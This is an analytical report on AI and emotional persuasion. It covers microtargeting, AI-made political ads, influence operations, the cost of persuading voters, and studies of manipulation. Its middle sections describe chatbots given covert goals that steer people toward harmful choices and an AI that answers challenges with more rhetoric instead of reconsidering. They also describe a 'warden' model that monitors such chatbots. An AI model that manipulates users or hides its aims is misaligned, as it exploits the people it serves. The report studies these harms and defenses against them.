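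A fact can also be an emotional appeal. For example, many British pig farms keep a sow that has just given birth in a crate too narrow for her to turn around. A fact-checker would count that as a claim, and it might well upset a reader. Someone who only counts claims would treat it the same as a claim about the price of pork.

The fundraising experiment offers some evidence of this overlap. Although the AI had instructions to give facts about impact, participants found it more empathetic than the canvassers and rated it higher on emotional activation and all six other persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about. These ratings make it hard to describe the AI's approach as purely rational. They don't prove that the facts worked by arousing feelings, though, because people who had just decided to donate may have rated the AI higher on everything.

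People who are persuaded by facts have not necessarily weighed the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without considering each one. Some of the apparent effect of information could therefore come from the number of arguments. Participants were also poor at noticing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

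None of the three studies varied only the emotion. The petition experiments come closest because participants reported their reactions, but the emotional and factual chatbots still made different arguments.

All three studies also used typed conversation, which may put emotional appeals at a disadvantage. In a 2016 field experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that deep canvassing on voters' doorsteps durably reduced prejudice against transgender people, but when chatbots tried deep canvassing in text, it was their least persuasive strategy. A canvasser can describe her own experiences while the voter sees her face, but a chatbot has no such experiences, and its users may know that.

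Voice and video might help less than this suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research showing that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and that adding good, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Those studies tested human communicators, so the results may not apply to an AI with an expressive voice and a realistic face.

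## How do campaigns and governments use it in practice?

Campaigns and governments mostly use AI to produce political content quickly and cheaply. Much of that content is emotional, but there is little public evidence that its makers measure how voters feel, either to choose a message or to check its effect. Chatbots change opinions in experiments, but few people will take the time to discuss politics with one outside an experiment.

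### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known claim to have swayed voters through their emotions came from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential race. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and match political messages to it. In a talk that September, he used gun rights as an example. Anxious, conscientious voters would see an ad about a burglary, which appeals to fear, while more traditional and agreeable voters would see a father and son out hunting, which appeals to family feeling.

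Some of the data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. About 300,000 Facebook users had taken his personality quiz, and his app also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan compared the quiz answers with the pages people had liked, then used likes to estimate the personalities of friends who hadn't taken the quiz. Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million American voters.

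Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated for three years and seized or obtained 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) concluded that Cambridge Analytica had probably exaggerated when it advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults. A partial list of the company's data from 2015 includes consumer records on about 160 million people, but personality profiles, with ten data points each, on only 30 million.

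The company's methods were ordinary too. Its analysts mainly used free, widely available software. Their models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data, if any, a particular campaign had used. It also found that the data Kogan supplied could not have been used in the Brexit referendum because it was about American voters.

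Nobody has shown that any of this changed votes. Cambridge Analytica never published a randomised experiment comparing the votes of people who saw matched and unmatched ads, and the ICO investigated the use of personal data, not its effect on the election. Trump's victory is not evidence either, since Cruz hired the same company and lost.

### Does microtargeting work?

Cambridge Analytica was selling political microtargeting, which means using data about individuals or small groups to decide which political message each receives. A campaign can choose among existing ads or write new ones. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested the first approach in 2023, using survey experiments to find out which ads worked best on which people. In one study, matching ads to people was at least 70% more persuasive on average than simpler strategies. But most of the advantage came from one of the two policies tested,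 and matching on more than one characteristic brought no further gain. A campaign may therefore benefit from knowing a voter's party without needing a personality profile.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested the second approach in 2024. They had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues for 8,587 people, using details participants had just supplied, such as age, education and party. Tailored messages raised support by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the study gives no sign that tailoring helped. In Hackenburg's later, much larger experiments on chatbots, personalisation helped, but by less than half a percentage point.

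None of these studies tested exactly what Nix had promised, which was to find and exploit each voter's emotional weakness. Tailoring messages to mood or anxiety might work better than tailoring them to age and party. But a campaign would first have to identify the anxious voters, and Cambridge Analytica's staff doubted that the company's predictions were reliable.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

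*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a count by the journalism organisation Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Total spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle. The increase is so large because 2024 spending must have been only about $60,000. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the ads and excludes what they paid AI companies to make them.

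It was still a small part of the campaign. The two sides together spent $463 million on ads for Senate races in the two weeks from 28 September to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

The Wesleyan project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 AI-made ads by May, 164 by early September and 220 by mid-October. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that advertisers had spent at least that amount on the 220 ads.

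For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found ads that use AI by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looking for AI visuals in the ads it was already tracking. These methods miss ads whose use of AI is hard to see, so the totals are too low. They could also distort the comparison between parties if one side's AI use is more conspicuous. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure.

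Many of the ads were plainly meant to provoke. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Republican advertisers also used AI to place opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The Wesleyan researchers counted ads and spending but did not measure viewers' emotional reactions, so their data don't show whether the ads had the intended emotional effect.

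Some advertisers use software to assess the tone of political messages. Digiday describes how XR, an advertising technology company, analysed the words and images in ads every night during the 2024 campaign. XR says it also used AI to assess voters' sentiment and engagement, and that this helped campaigns refine negative messages. This is closer to the loop of observing, predicting and testing, but XR is describing its own product. A score for positive or negative sentiment also might not distinguish fear from anger.

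FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that AI-made ads may also hurt the campaigns that run them, because Americans distrust AI. It notes that Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for his AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani in New York's 2025 mayoral race. That criticism doesn't show that the ads lost him votes, though.

### Fabricated speech and chatbots that contact voters

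In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, read out posts from X. PolitiFact reports that Talarico wrote the posts but that the footage of him reading them was fake. Generating the performance, instead of having a narrator quote the posts, let the committee choose his expression and tone of voice, which affect how viewers feel about a speaker. The ad could therefore influence viewers' emotions even where its words were accurate, but nobody has published a test comparing it with a plain quotation.

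Campaigns also use AI to contact voters directly. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that candidates use it to personalise their outreach. Personalising a message is much simpler than holding a conversation, and there are few well-documented cases of chatbots exchanging texts with voters. The nearest well-known example is an AI phone caller named Ashley, which Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using in December 2023. Ashley adapted its conversations to the issues each voter cared about, rather than to the voter's mood.

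A campaign that keeps whichever AI-written fundraising message raises the most money might unintentionally end up using an alarming one, just as the language app ended up using guilt.

### Influence operations

Governments and their contractors use LLMs to write propaganda under false identities. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and articles. It found no sign that its services had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. In June 2025 it described another operation, from China, that wrote posts for both sides of divisive arguments in American politics. Such posts seem intended to make people angry with each other, but OpenAI reported what the operators wrote and how many people responded, not what readers felt.

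Operators sometimes leave their instructions visible by mistake. In 2024 the security company Recorded Future described a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, which it called CopyCop. Some articles still included notes from the language model showing that it had been instructed to use a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The operators specified this tone for the articles, but there is no public sign that they checked whether readers became more cynical.

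Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a related site, DCWeekly, in 2025. After the site started using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as its earlier articles.

A Chinese company called GoLaxy may have had more ambitious plans. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents about a system that would profile individuals from social media and write messages to suit them, much as Cambridge Analytica had promised to do. GoLaxy denied doing psychological profiling. The documents are evidence of what the company hoped to sell, but they don't show whether the system worked.

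### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

Ordinary campaigning persuades few people, so an expensive new method doesn't have to be very effective to match it. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, and estimated that its average effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election is zero. The exceptions were mostly contacts made long before election day, whose effects faded, and campaigns that put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters.

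Chen and colleagues compared the cost of chatbots and video ads. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, and was still about 5 points higher a month later. The researchers then asked what it would cost to get people to watch or to talk. For a chatbot, the calculation is:

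cost per persuaded voter = total cost ÷ (people reached × share who talk × effect per conversation)

A "persuaded voter" here is an average. If each conversation raises support by 5 points, or 0.05, 20 conversations produce one additional supporter, so persuading one voter costs 20 times as much as one conversation.

The researchers tried recruiting people through ads on Meta's platforms that invited them to chat, similar ads that offered $1, and Prolific, a website for research surveys, where participants were paid. Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation. In the table, the cost per person is the cost of one conversation or one showing of the video ad.

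| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives almost the same range, $48 to $75 for chatbots, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

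The comparison depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video ad would have only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, where people don't have to pay attention, but that a chatbot would keep its full effect. The 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of the YouTube ad to about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530.

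I don't think the study establishes that chatbots are cheaper than ads. The researchers chose the low figure of 1% for ads because real campaigns have such small effects, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Even if the 1% is right, chatbots are cheaper only if they keep roughly half to three-quarters of their experimental effect, depending on how the campaign recruits people.

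The study also measured whether people agreed with a policy, not how they voted. Someone who comes to support lower tuition fees for immigrants may still vote for the same candidate as before.

The study also does not show how much emotion contributed to either method, because the researchers did not compare them with unemotional versions. Both methods appealed partly to emotion. The chatbot had instructions to show compassion, acknowledge people's emotions and build rapport through vulnerability, while the teacher described excellent students who could not afford college.

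### The exposure problem

Experiments on political chatbots skip the hardest part of campaigning, which is getting someone's attention. Their participants have already agreed to take part, usually for money, and then talk for several minutes. Chen and colleagues instead tried to attract people to a chatbot with a Meta ad that offered them a dollar. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (fewer than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

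This largely cancels the chatbot's advantage. If 1,000 people see the invitation, about nine will have a conversation, and an effect of 5 percentage points on each produces 0.44 persuaded voters. A video ad with an effect of 0.05 percentage points produces 0.5 persuaded voters for every 1,000 people who see it. The cost also depends on what counts as a conversation. The $53 in the table includes people who sent only one message, and counting only those who sent at least two raises it to about $74.

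Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are currently easier to scale. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000 of them. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

Their projection for Meta is higher than either, at 57,000 persuaded voters. But it assumes that a campaign could show the invitation to 130 million American adults and that they would respond at the same rate as the 8,253 people in the test. The researchers suspect this is too optimistic, because a university ran the test ads and people may trust a university more than a campaign. People who came through Meta also seemed less willing to engage with the chatbot than those on Prolific, so each conversation might be less persuasive.

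More persuasive models can help persuade voters who are already talking to a chatbot, but they don't get more voters to start talking. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 percentage points immediately afterwards, compared with 13.5 for a short video. If an advantage of that size lasted, it would reduce the cost per persuaded voter by about a third. However, all of these participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

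Exposure is much less of a problem for a company whose chatbot people already use. Someone who asks an assistant which candidate would lower her rent has started the conversation herself, so no campaign had to pay for her attention. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that anyone who gained control of such a system could use it for mass persuasion. But the subject still has to come up, and it seldom did in the eight-week experiment on basic income.

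## How is AI manipulation measured, and can people notice or resist it?

How often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics poorly predicts how much people's beliefs and behavior change after talking to it. In the largest study to measure both, a chatbot used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate people, but this usually made no detectable difference to what they believed or did. People seldom notice a chatbot's hidden goal, and labels don't seem to help much. In one small experiment, a second AI model that monitored the conversation and advised the user helped much more, although it also made people warier of honest chatbots.

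### Counting tactics and measuring effects

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that can cause grogginess and a slower, gentler one. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. They could then act on their opinion, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

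The researchers randomly assigned people to learn about the subject in one of three ways:

- from information cards that favoured one side;
- from a chatbot with a covert goal of promoting one side, and instructions not to deceive people or invent facts;
- from a chatbot with a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Another LLM then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on outside sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It flagged at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a covert goal. Fear appeals counted only if they exaggerated or invented a danger, so an honest warning would not count.

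The table shows what share of people who began on the opposite side switched to the one that the cards or chatbot favoured.

| Subject | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, the difference between the two chatbots could easily be due to chance. So could the differences in nine of the twelve comparisons between them, including all six that measured actions. Most of the chatbots' advantage over the cards on policy and finance therefore didn't depend on the extra tactics, and a company could remove them all and still have a chatbot that steers people almost as well.

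Health was the main exception, but the researchers did not count tactics there. People rated the health chatbot as more knowledgeable and helpful when it had instructions to manipulate, so it may have done better partly because it was less dull to talk to. Results for Indian participants differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another.

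Akbulut and colleagues also found that people changed their beliefs less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside sources. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did.

These correlations don't show that guilt backfires or that scapegoating works, because the chatbot chose its own tactics, as in the e-book experiment. If it started appealing to fear when someone kept disagreeing, fear would appear mostly in conversations that were already failing to persuade. Differences between topics could also produce misleading correlations, since corrupt middlemen are an easy target in an argument about Indian farm subsidies, and people may be easier to persuade about subsidies than about facial recognition.

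The counts are uncertain. The LLM that did the counting was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on harder cases, most of which an earlier version had flagged. Counts also depend on whether the chatbot is talking to real people or simulated users. With simulated users, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not, roughly double the rates with real people.

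### Hidden goals without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with 233 people and GPT-4o. Each person considered three imaginary problems, which were either purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional difficulties (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, which for the emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

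In purchase decisions, people moved to a harmful option 28% of the time when the chatbot was neutral, 61% when it had a hidden goal, and 60% when it also had a list of established psychological tactics. The 28% figure is from the paper's results section, but the abstract gives 36%. For emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option 13% of the time with the neutral chatbot and about 42% with either manipulative one.

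Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But even the chatbot without a list of tactics was instructed to consider the person's emotions and the vulnerabilities associated with their personality, and it received points for steering them towards a harmful option. The experiment therefore shows only that GPT-4o did not need the list. Akbulut's experiments include a better test of what a hidden goal does by itself, in which the chatbot had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive.

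When GPT-4o had the list, it mostly chose pleasant tactics. It tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases, but used guilt trips in only 5% and 2%. A test focused mainly on guilt and fear would miss most of this. People's choices were all hypothetical, and they might be more careful when their own money or friends are involved.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

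Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated conversations between five models and users asking for information or advice, based on real Reddit questions. All but three of the 7,657 replies written without instructions to persuade contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques.

The figure is so high because the list includes giving reasons. A chatbot that explains why someone should see a dentist counts as using "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of replies. The emotional techniques varied more. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Popular human answers to the same Reddit questions contained fewer techniques but appealed to negative emotions more often. The users in these conversations were simulated, so the audit measures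 how often models use the techniques but doesn't measure their effect.

Users may face more pressure from an AI when they disagree with it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI's analysis, it responded with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is sure may therefore get a more persuasive answer that is no more accurate. The researchers advise people to check the AI's work outside the conversation.

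Training can make unrequested persuasion more common. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples of persuasion about harmless subjects. The model became more likely to persuade people, unprompted, on controversial and harmful subjects. Training a chatbot to sell shoes could therefore change how it talks about other things.

### Do people notice?

Sabour and colleagues asked participants for general comments on their chatbot, but did not ask whether it had ulterior motives. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people whose chatbot had the list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only a hidden goal. The list did not make the chatbot more effective. In the scenarios about emotional problems, 8% to 10% of people with a manipulative chatbot mentioned such signs, which was not reliably more than the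 2.5% with the neutral chatbot. Others may have noticed without saying so, but at least three-quarters of people in every manipulative group described the chatbot as helpful.

Emotional language might also distract people from bad reasoning. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested this with fallacious arguments, such as that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. LLMs turned 200 such arguments into 800 emotional versions, for example by replacing neutral words with loaded ones or inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets play. Paid readers then said which of five fallacies, if any, each argument contained.

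Readers found it harder to name the fallacy in an argument when the wording was emotional. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 for the original arguments to about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a drop that the paper's abstract reports as 14.5%. Readers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at naming the fallacy. They noticed a problem in 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions. They found the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, and they gave most arguments the lowest possible rating.

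This experiment comes closer than most to varying only the emotion, because Chen and colleagues told the LLMs to preserve the reasoning, which they did 89% of the time in an earlier check. But the experiment included no unemotional rewrites for comparison, so some of the drop could come from the rewriting itself. Every argument in the test was also fallacious, so the results can't show whether readers became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just less willing to call anything a fallacy.

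The emotions readers reported were more strongly associated with their scores. Readers who felt fear scored 0.28 and those who felt sadness scored 0.34, compared with 0.44 for those who felt nothing and 0.53 for those who felt enjoyment. Fear may have impaired readers' reasoning, but the effect could also run the other way, since someone who misses the flaw in a frightening argument has more reason to be frightened by it.

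### Labels, warnings and training

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to give them little protection. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some saw a label saying an AI wrote the message, some saw one saying a human expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, even though almost everyone who saw a label believed it. People may have been persuaded by the arguments themselves, which the labels didn't change.

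A label can disclose a chatbot's goal. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a "Sponsored" label helped more people identify the promoted books but did not clearly change which books they chose.

Training people to recognise manipulation has had modest success. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos explaining tricks such as emotionally manipulative language, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising the tricks in a test question. Recognising a trick in a short post is easier than resisting a chatbot that can change its approach. The chatbots in Akbulut's experiments were also persuasive without using many recognisable tricks.

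Training can also make people more suspicious of news in general. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach players to spot fake news. They found that players became more likely to call any news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

### A second model that watches the conversation

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a different kind of protection: a "warden" LLM that reads the conversation between a user and a chatbot and can privately advise the user after each message. The warden cannot read the chatbot's private reasoning or block it from responding.

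The researchers asked 120 people to make four decisions with a chatbot's help: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the chatbot secretly tried to steer them to a bad choice. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden, a second AI model that watched the chatbot, and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was clear for every decision except hiring, where it was smaller and could be due to chance. The warden was an older, weaker model than the chatbot, so protecting users from an advanced chatbot may not require an equally advanced model.

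The warden also raised false alarms. When the chatbot was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how many chatbots are manipulative. Let *m* be the share of a user's conversations in which the chatbot has a harmful hidden goal. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 of those conversations and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones, so it reduces the total when:

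35*m* > 8.6(1 − *m*)

This is true if *m* is above about 0.2, or one conversation in five. The threshold would be lower if manipulated decisions did people more harm than overcautious ones, and some of the overcaution was harmless. For example, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, wary users typically offered it individual files instead. Both effects are rough estimates because there were only 120 participants.

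It is not clear why the warden works. People may have followed its advice, or an alert of any kind may have made them more careful. In simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues found some evidence that the content of the advice matters. If so, the warden may work partly as a second opinion on the decision. That could explain how it protected people even though scores from manipulation detectors were almost unrelated to belief change in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

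### What AI companies test for

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for powerful manipulative abilities to the framework it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of this work, and Google published early results from them with Gemini 3 Pro. These experiments can detect small effects on people, but ethical rules bar researchers from inducing the severe harm that the framework is meant to prevent.

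Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, that the model should not manipulate people. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should be suspicious of any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing. These rules combine two of the philosophers' tests, whether a feeling fits the situation and whether the influence is hidden. Before release, Anthropic tests its models partly through automated conversations that other models score for deception and flattery. These tests measure how often Claude behaves badly with simulated users, not how much it changes real people's beliefs. Anthropic's researchers did measure persuasion in people in 2024, and found that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones.

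Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for manipulation by having models try to persuade other models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training method that makes models harder to persuade, reducing the shifts in their opinions by up to 62%. This is useful for AI agents that deal with each other, but it doesn't protect people.

In its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It did not say in the announcement which criteria persuasion failed to meet. It said it would instead rely on its rules for how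 models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that including persuasion had been one of the original framework's strengths, and noted that other companies' frameworks also lacked it.

OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three levels of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls the company's approach "exploratory". Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which are very different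 from a companion app that makes a lonely user feel guilty for leaving.

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to a model's hacking ability.

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often works better for manipulation than testing it beforehand. Monitoring can reveal a network of fake accounts that no laboratory test would find, and a chatbot's influence depends on the instructions and subject it is given. But monitoring conversations mostly reveals tactics, and Akbulut's results suggest that tactics don't reliably predict effects. To measure effects after release, OpenAI would need a comparison group, which it already has whenever it runs an A/B test of a new model. It could ask a sample of users in each group what they believe before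 and after they talk to the chatbot.

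## Could superior emotional skill concentrate economic or political power?

A company that measures how its chatbot affects people's feelings and behavior can use the results to make the chatbot more influential. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that this ability could make a few companies much richer, or give a few politicians or AI developers control over public opinion. Some steps in these arguments are supported by good evidence, while others are forecasts. The weakest step is often the assumption that the power would come from emotional skill, when it could come from a large audience or a large supply of facts.

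### The data feedback loop

One economic argument is that a lead in emotional influence would grow by itself:

1. A company with more users collects more data on how people react.
2. More data make its system better at influencing people.
3. Better influence attracts more users or keeps existing ones for longer.
4. Rivals can't get comparable data elsewhere.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second has some evidence. Meta's model for writing ads got 6.7% more clicks after training on predicted clicks. But the benefit of extra data shrinks as a company collects more. Suppose a company tests two reminders that about 5% of people click on. It would usually detect a difference in click rates of about 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 users, and about 0.04 points with 10 million. A thousand times as many users let it detect differences only about 30 times smaller. A company with more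 users can find many small improvements that a smaller rival would miss, but both will find anything that works really well.

Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Chai's training brought more users back after 30 days, but when Meta trained a chatbot to get heart reactions from users, it became less helpful and ended some conversations for no reason. A system can get better at producing the reaction it is trained on without more people wanting to use it.

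The fourth premise is doubtful because companies can buy data. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Hackenburg's first study of political persuasion trained its reward model on 56,283 conversations, which would cost less than $200,000 at that rate. But paid strangers can't supply all the data a large company has, such as years of purchase records or months of conversations with the same person.

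### Attachment as a switching cost

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by moving to a competitor. For someone attached to an AI companion, this includes the companion itself. If keeping it is worth $15 a month more to her than starting again with an equally good one, its maker can charge up to $15 a month more than a rival before she leaves. The maker could instead keep the price the same and show her more advertisements.

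The grief over GPT-4o and Replika is good evidence that some users would find switching painful. The studies of those episodes did not measure how much more users would pay to stay, so the size of the switching cost is unknown. Barnes forecast a similar effect with assistants. If an assistant is reliably right about things a person can check, she may start to trust it about things she can't, let it summarise the news for her, and become locked in to that product. In another forecast, *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) suggests that lasting relationships with humanlike AI could make it more persuasive.

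Competition can return some of the profit to users, because a company that expects to earn money from attached customers later has a reason to attract them with a generous free service now. Users could also move to a rival app and keep much of their companion's character. Companion apps save memories and personality as written notes, and the rival could recreate the character from an exported copy. The copy might not convince everyone. One user felt that his companion, Rui, depended on GPT-4o itself.

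Attachment also doesn't concentrate a market by itself. If ten companies each have a million devoted users, each has some power over its own users, but none dominates. To pull ahead, a company would also need new users to prefer its model. Making the model warmer may not achieve that, because Kirk and colleagues found that attachment stopped increasing once warmth was not far above that of a typical 2025 model.

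### When steering buyers harms them

A platform might also profit by steering people towards bad products, especially when those people are easy to tempt. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) mentions companies that estimate people's "prime vulnerability moments" and then send them ads for beauty products. The paper's mathematical model covers the more general case of a platform that knows which products will seem better than they are.

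In the model, a "glossy" product might look attractive, or have costs that are hidden or arrive late. Each product is either good or bad, and a user learns which by using it. She never gets bad news from a good product but eventually gets it from a bad one. If the bad product is glossy, she gets no bad news until the gloss wears off.

Neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy until AI lets the platform learn this from the behaviour of similar customers. The user's only mistake in the model is that she doesn't realise the platform knows this, so she never asks why it is offering her this product.

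In the model, good products are never glossy. Suppose that half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy. Every glossy product is then bad, while a product without gloss has a two-thirds chance of being good. The platform can use what it knows to help the user by offering products without gloss, or to exploit her by offering glossy ones.

Which of these earns more depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose a user of a bad product without gloss gets the first bad news after a month on average, and the platform earns money until then. The table shows the chance that the user has had no bad news after three months.

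| Product offered | If gloss lasts two weeks on average | If gloss lasts ten months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Not glossy | 68% | 68% |
| Glossy | 10% | 82% |

If gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns more from products without it, which are also better for the user. If gloss lasts, the platform earns more from a product it knows to be bad. My numbers are invented and ignore prices, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same pattern in a model with prices, where AI makes users better off when gloss is short-lived and worse off when it lasts. The platform's profits rise in both cases, so high profits don't show that it is manipulating anyone.

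When gloss is long-lived, a wider choice of products makes things worse, because the platform is more likely to find a profitable glossy one. With the numbers above, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. The version of the model published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) has the same main results.

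These results are theorems, and the model contains no measurements of how long gloss lasts in real markets. Gloss probably wears off after one bite of a bad biscuit, but a credit card with delayed fees could seem like a good deal for a year. The model also has only one platform. A rival could offer products without gloss, but as in the simulated markets that rewarded deception, competition would help only if customers could tell which platform was honest while the other one's products still looked good.

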